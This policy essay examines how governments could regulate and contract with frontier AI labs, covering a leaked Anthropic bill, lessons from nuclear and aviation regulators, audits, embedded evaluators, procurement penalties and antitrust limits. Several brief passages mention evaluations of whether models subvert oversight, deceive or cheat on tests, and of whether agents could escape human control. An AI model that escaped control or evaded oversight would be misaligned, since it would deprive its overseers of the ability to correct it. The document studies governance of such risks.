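In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

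Independent evaluators would check the labs' models. A lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to notify the Commerce Department of any imminent risk within 72 hours.

Safety advocates preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026) complained in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft had no licensing or standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Boeing's certification staff had a similar conflict of interest, because they worked for the company they were checking.

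The draft tells the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says it doesn't mention the harm from leaving the model on the market. The draft would also override some state laws on AI safety. Anthropic said the wording of that part was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in a few areas, including AI companies' security and models that escape containment.

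Anthropic could sincerely support regulation and still want the draft to limit the government. After Commerce's export restrictions in June and the Pentagon's blacklisting, it might want a judge to review any ban. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the draft showed that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

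The draft bill is evidence of what a company wants, but Congress hasn't passed it. If it did, the Commerce Department, which promotes American labs abroad, would be the only agency able to ask a court to stop their models. To do so, it would have to argue in public that a product it had recommended to foreign governments might kill people.

### Regulating a company the government partly owns

Owning shares in a lab would give the government a direct financial reason to regulate it leniently. Suppose the US government owned 5 percent of a lab worth $1 trillion, and a safety rule would reduce the lab's value by 1 percent. The government's stake would lose $500 million in value, more than the Federal Trade Commission spends in a year.

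If the rule also made a $2 trillion disaster 1 percentage point less likely, its expected benefit to the public would be $20 billion, and it would cost the lab's shareholders $10 billion. A government that considered both would adopt the rule. But the loss would show up in the share price immediately, and nobody could identify the disaster that the rule prevented.

General Motors is a useful test of whether state ownership affects regulators. The US government took about 61 percent of the company in the 2009 bailout. Faulty ignition switches in some GM cars could turn off the engine and disable the airbags, and GM's compensation fund linked them to 124 deaths. The federal car safety agency decided against a formal investigation in 2010, while the government was a major shareholder. GM recalled the cars in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares.

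The agency had also declined to investigate in 2007, before the government owned any of GM, and the company had concealed what it knew about the defect. The agency could therefore have made the same mistakes without the bailout. Still, government ownership gave people a reason to doubt the agency's decisions, and an AI regulator would face the same suspicion.

The government can have this conflict without owning shares. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licenses. Officials are supposed to refuse licenses for sales that endanger national security, but under this arrangement the government would earn money from the sales they approve.

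### Regulators that have acted against labs

Other regulators have investigated or sued labs that the government supports. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. Both companies appeared on the reported list of planned national champions a few weeks later, so neither the investigation nor the plan to promote them had prevented the other.

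A government can also use an investigation to pressure a company. President Trump removed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025, which made it less independent of the White House, and Anthropic was in a public dispute with the administration. OpenAI also received a subpoena, which makes it less likely that the investigation is simply a grudge against Anthropic. The outcome will be better evidence of the motive, since dropping the case after a lab makes a political concession would suggest that the commission wanted something other than consumer protection.

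State governments have less reason to protect a national champion. Attorneys general take no part in promoting American AI abroad, and suing a large company can help them win votes. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users.

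These cases concern what companies told their customers and how the products affected those customers. Consumer protection law is less suited to preventing a catastrophe, because a lab might describe its model honestly and still release something dangerous. Anthropic's draft bill would leave state child safety laws in place but override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so states would keep more power over harm to individual users than over the largest risks.

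### Splitting the promoter from the regulator

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage companies to build nuclear reactors and make sure the reactors were safe. In the mid-1960s it updated a study of severe reactor accidents, and the draft estimated that one might kill as many as 45,000 people. The commission kept the results private until 1973. At hearings in 1972, several of its experts said they doubted that emergency cooling systems would work, and critics accused the agency of suppressing such doubts.

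Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to a separate energy agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. It did this partly for safety and partly because, after the 1973 oil crisis, the government wanted one agency to develop new sources of energy.

At first the split changed less than its supporters had hoped, because most of the regulators moved to the new agency. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. The agency then hired more inspectors and tightened its rules. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for about two years because operators had been sleeping on duty, a step that would have been harder for an agency that also promoted nuclear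 power.

The NRC could still be too lenient with the companies it regulated. In 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a safety inspection by several weeks. Workers later found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that officials had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

Japan didn't create an independent nuclear regulator until 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster. Its nuclear safety agency had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and after the disaster a parliamentary commission concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. The two countries also differed in other ways, including the risk of tsunamis, so the comparison doesn't prove that a separate regulator would have prevented the disaster.

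Critics say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes reactors too slow and expensive to build. American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after 1978, but orders had already begun to collapse because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and construction costs were rising. Whether or not the NRC contributed to the decline, a regulator that isn't blamed when reactors go unbuilt has a reason to be too cautious.

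The FAA's history shows that changing an agency's legal purpose isn't enough to end its dependence on the firms it regulates. The FAA also had a duty to promote its industry, until Congress removed most of that duty in 1996 after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida. Two decades later, the agency still relied on Boeing's employees to certify the 737 MAX.

A president can also push a separate regulator toward promoting the industry it oversees. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to give more weight to the benefits of nuclear power. The next month he fired one of its commissioners.

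## Which terms of purchase and support would reward safety?

A government can ask labs for more safety without waiting for stronger regulators, because it already decides what to buy and which firms to help. Governments have tried most of the possible terms in other industries, with mixed results.

### Audits and insurance as conditions of sale

Much of a lab's safety work can't be written into an enforceable contract, but a contract can require a favorable report from an independent auditor who has seen the lab's private records. A lab that skimps on safety then risks losing the sale.

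*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out how such audits could work. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security and its internal use of models, because a model can do harm before anyone outside can buy it. The paper grades audits by how much confidence they justify. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. Level 2, which the paper recommends that leading labs adopt soon, requires more private information and covers the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the lab, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

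Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, with the strictest requirements in areas like health and defense. They also want public contracts to require labs to have explicit insurance for AI risks. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies, which gives businesses that know they aren't covered a financial reason to prefer audited models. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help mostly with everyday operational risks, and much less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

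Even so, Brundage and colleagues doubt that procurement rules would be enough, "no matter how strong". Some labs don't sell to governments, and Safe Superintelligence, which wants to build superhuman AI before offering any products, may not care what customers want. They therefore also discuss a legal duty for every lab above some threshold.

Audits can also fail when labs shop around for a lenient auditor, or when governments demand more audits than competent people can perform. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts. Congress responded by creating a board that inspects auditors and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI.

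Britain has required a simple security certificate, Cyber Essentials, from many government suppliers since 2014. The government has reported that organizations with the certificate's controls make 92 percent fewer cyber insurance claims. Careful firms are more likely to get certified, so the certificate probably explains only part of the difference. For years the Pentagon let most contractors vouch for their own data security, but it had so little confidence in the results that it began phasing in outside assessments in November 2025.

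Requiring insurance has a precedent in construction. Since 1935, builders on large federal projects have needed a bond from a company that pays if they don't finish. Before issuing the bond, the company checks the builder's finances and record, and it may refuse a bad risk. An insurer of AI catastrophes would lack the decades of past failures that these companies can learn from.

### The evaluators already inside the labs

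An audit shortly before a sale may come too late to catch a safety problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, and that tests of a finished model could not have caught it.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team in October, from the nonprofit METR. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of three assessments differ quite a lot:

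| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models try to subvert oversight | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and cheating |
| What the lab can keep out of the report | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

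METR took no payment for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and Transluce isn't taking any from OpenAI either. Working unpaid gives evaluators one less reason to please the lab, but it leaves them dependent on donors and wouldn't work for dozens of audits a year.

The first results were useful, and an ordinary customer could not have discovered any of them. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report, it accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the evidence for it, and found that the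 company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

The public saw much less of the evidence than the evaluators did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other AI developers.

OpenAI's evaluators have narrower access. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the program but argued that it fell short of Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic. By December 4 Apollo had said that the limits might prevent a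 definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at the labs, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Bank supervisors get their authority from the law, but even that isn't always enough. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks.

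A government buyer could fix part of this by making an evaluator's access a condition of its contract, so that a lab that ended the access would lose the contract. The buyer could also require that a few officials with security clearances be able to read the unredacted report, which would keep the lab's secrets from its rivals. OpenAI has already agreed that a safety committee of its foundation's board will get Transluce's complete findings.

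### What public buyers ask for now

The audits promised in the White House accord are voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Applicants to the American export program have to name target countries, explain who will build, own and run the data centers, and list the federal help they want, according to the Federal Register (2025). Mondaq reports that a proposal is stronger if American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and a rival's from a country of concern. The Commerce Department could also require a recent outside audit for faster export reviews. This would be a strong incentive because labs care more about those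 reviews than about most government contracts. However, the department would then be judging the safety of products it wants to sell.

European public buyers can use a voluntary set of model contract clauses for AI, which experts working with the European Commission updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems requires suppliers to manage risks, keep records and allow audits. The clauses work better for an application, such as one that screens benefit claims, than for the frontier model it runs on, because the supplier may be a reseller with no right to see the lab's records.

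British guidance from 2025 focuses on getting bidders to disclose how they use AI. In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office told US agencies to avoid getting locked in to one AI vendor, for example by making sure they can move their data and models. The memo was mostly about cost and competition, but an agency that can switch vendors is also better able to punish one for poor safety.

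### Paying for a second supplier

A buyer with two suppliers can move orders away from the less safe one. In the early 1980s, the Pratt & Whitney engine in the US Air Force's F-16 fighters tended to stall, and the Air Force was unhappy with the engine and with how slowly the company was fixing it. The Air Force paid General Electric to develop an alternative and in 1984 gave General Electric about three-quarters of the next year's order. Pratt & Whitney produced a more reliable engine and offered better warranties.

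The Pentagon made the opposite choice for the F-35. It canceled the second engine in 2011 after spending about $3 billion, because finishing it would have cost roughly another $3 billion. GAO had calculated in 2007 that competition would need to save 10 to 12 percent to pay for itself. In 2014 an engine of the remaining type caught fire on a runway, and the military had to ground every F-35 for a while and could only fix the engine, since it had no other to switch to.

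A second AI supplier should cost far less, since private customers already pay for its research. The ministry mainly has to pay for security clearances, for connecting the model to its systems, and for regular use, so that its staff know how the model behaves. This arrangement can still fail if officials send the second lab so little work that nobody could switch to it in an emergency, or if both labs rely on the same cloud company or reuse the same flawed safeguard.

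### Comparing labs with each other

In 1985, the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed yardstick competition, a way to regulate firms when only they know their true costs. The regulator pays each firm the average cost of similar firms. If three hospitals treat the same illness for $8,000, $10,000 and $12,000, the first gets $11,000, the average of the other two, and keeps the $3,000 difference. It also keeps any further savings, because its own costs don't affect its price.

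A ministry could use the same idea for safety. Suppose it runs 1,000 secret tests on two labs' models and pays the lab with fewer failures $100,000 for each failure in the gap between them. If lab A fails 20 tests and lab B fails 50, A earns an extra $3 million. If the tests are harder than expected and each lab fails 30 more, the payment doesn't change. Officials therefore don't need to know in advance what failure rate is achievable.

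The main danger of paying labs bonuses for test results is that they will neglect whatever the tests miss. Something similar happened after Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, began paying hospitals a fixed price for each type of case in 1983, based on average costs. Hospitals sent patients home sooner. Researchers found that death rates didn't rise, but the share of patients who went home in an unstable condition rose from 10 to 15 percent. The ministry should therefore change the tests often and not tie all of the money to their results.

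England's water regulator compares companies, and it examines mergers partly because each one leaves it with fewer firms to compare. But it depended on data from the companies themselves. In 2019 it announced a £126 million penalty package for Southern Water, which had hidden failures at its sewage works for years. A ministry comparing AI labs should therefore run its own tests or pay someone else to run them. It also needs a minimum standard, since the better of two labs may still be dangerous.

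Evaluators have started to produce information that is comparable across companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether several companies' internal AI agents could set up an operation beyond human control. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model.

### Support that a government can withdraw

The threat of losing government business can offset the moral hazard of state protection, but only if labs believe it.

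NASA made a believable threat in 2006, when it chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler to develop cargo spacecraft. It promised Rocketplane Kistler about $207 million but paid it only as the company reached agreed milestones. When Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise enough private money, NASA ended the agreement in 2007, after paying about $32 million, and gave what was left to another company. NASA had lost little, still had SpaceX, and didn't yet depend on either of them. (The failure was financial, so it was also much easier to prove than poor safety work.)

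A government that already depends on a lab could threaten penalties short of ending its contracts, such as freezing new orders, moving a fifth of the work to other suppliers or suspending help with exports. Officials are more likely to impose these penalties than to cut off a supplier whose model the tax office relies on. They could also announce the penalties in advance and let a body outside the purchasing department decide when they apply, so that the people who rely on the lab can't quietly excuse it from them.

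However, penalties for accidents give labs a reason to hide them. It would be better to penalize concealment, failed audits and faults that a lab knew about and didn't fix. The government also has to keep these penalties separate from its other disputes with a lab, or the threat of them will be a much weaker deterrent.

### Usage limits set by law

A law that limits what an agency may do with AI stops labs from competing to offer that agency the fewest restrictions. The law is also public, whereas outsiders have seen only parts of the labs' agreements on classified work.

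The EU's AI Act has banned several uses of AI since February 2025, including most live facial recognition by police in public places. No vendor can win a police contract by being more permissive about those uses. But the act exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, the area in which the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed.

Officials may also get around a ban. San Francisco and Austin both restricted their police forces' use of facial recognition, but in 2024 the Washington Post reported that officers had asked neighboring agencies to run searches for them. A law for AI would need to cover borrowed systems and give an inspector access to classified records. Legislators may be slow, and a lab will often learn about a new danger first. The law should therefore set a minimum and leave labs free to warn about uses it doesn't cover, or to decline to sell for them.

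### Can labs agree to be careful?

Labs might prefer to agree on common safeguards among themselves, but they worry about antitrust law. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

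The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something, since executives can say similar things in public without a deal. But an agreement to delay new models would be legally risky, because it would limit what customers can buy. The Supreme Court has been unsympathetic to safety as an excuse. In 1978 it ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding by its members, supposedly to prevent unsafe buildings.

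Judges have reason to be suspicious when competitors cooperate on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint program on pollution controls to delay those controls, and the companies settled. AI labs could likewise use safety talks to agree on how little to spend on safety.

Labs might break the law by jointly refusing a government's terms. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C. who had together stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their pay. A court might treat a joint refusal to accept "any lawful use" differently, because it would concern ethics more than money, but few corporate lawyers would advise taking the risk.

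In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. There is a good precedent in cybersecurity, where the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission explained in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about threats without breaking antitrust law. Guidance lets labs warn each other about a dangerous technique without also protecting a deal on prices or release dates. It doesn't stop private lawsuits like the one from September, though courts may find it persuasive.

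A government can avoid much of the problem by writing the same safety terms into every lab's contract, so the labs don't need to agree with each other.

### A contract with two labs

This ministry and its numbers are invented. It buys $80 million of AI services a year from labs A and B, and pays each lab another $10 million to keep a tested model ready on its network. The labs earn 50 cents of profit on each dollar of services, and the $10 million just covers their costs. Every year an auditor whom the ministry chooses and pays examines both labs, and the results determine the next year's orders:

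| Audit result | Orders from A | Orders from B | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | $40 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| A passes, B fails | $64 million | $16 million | $32 million |
| A fails, B passes | $16 million | $64 million | $8 million |
| Both fail | $20 million | $20 million | $10 million |

Lab A can do extra safety work for $4 million a year, which raises its chance of passing from 50 to 90 percent. Suppose B does the same work and also has a 90 percent chance of passing. A's expected profit is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 32 = $21.2 million if A passes, and 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = $8.2 million if it fails. Passing is therefore worth $13 million to A. Because the work makes passing 40 percentage points more likely, it is worth $5.2 million, which is more than it costs. If B skipped the work, A's work would be worth $6.8 million to A.

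Now suppose the ministry's staff depend so heavily on each model that it can move only $8 million of orders after one lab fails, and none if both do. Or suppose the audit is superficial, so a lab that skips the work still passes 75 percent of the time. The $4 million of safety work is then worth this much to A:

| | Ministry can move most orders | Ministry can move few orders |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough audit | $5.2 million | $1.6 million |
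| Superficial audit | $1.95 million | $0.6 million |

The lab does the safety work only if the audit is thorough and the ministry can actually switch suppliers. The $10 million standby payments are therefore part of what the ministry pays for safety, even in years when it doesn't switch.

The labs could exploit a weakness in the contract by agreeing to skip the safety work. Each expects to earn $17.5 million if both skip it, compared with $15.9 million, after paying for the work, if both do it. When both skip it, they fail about equally often and lose little business to each other. Such an agreement would be illegal, but the ministry could also make it unprofitable by cutting each lab's orders below about $6.6 million when both fail. The ministry would then need a substitute in the meantime, perhaps an open-weight model that it had already downloaded and tested.

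If a lab reports a fault before the auditor finds it, the ministry should also let the lab keep its orders and give it 60 days to fix the fault. Hiding a fault should count as a failed audit.

The contract is still tiny for a large lab. Anthropic took in $5.2 million about every 41 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The ministry could pay for better safeguards on its own version of a model, but its spending would have to reach about $6 billion a year to justify a $400 million safety program. If twenty governments accepted the same audit, their combined spending could come closer to that sum, and a lab that failed the audit would lose orders in all twenty countries.
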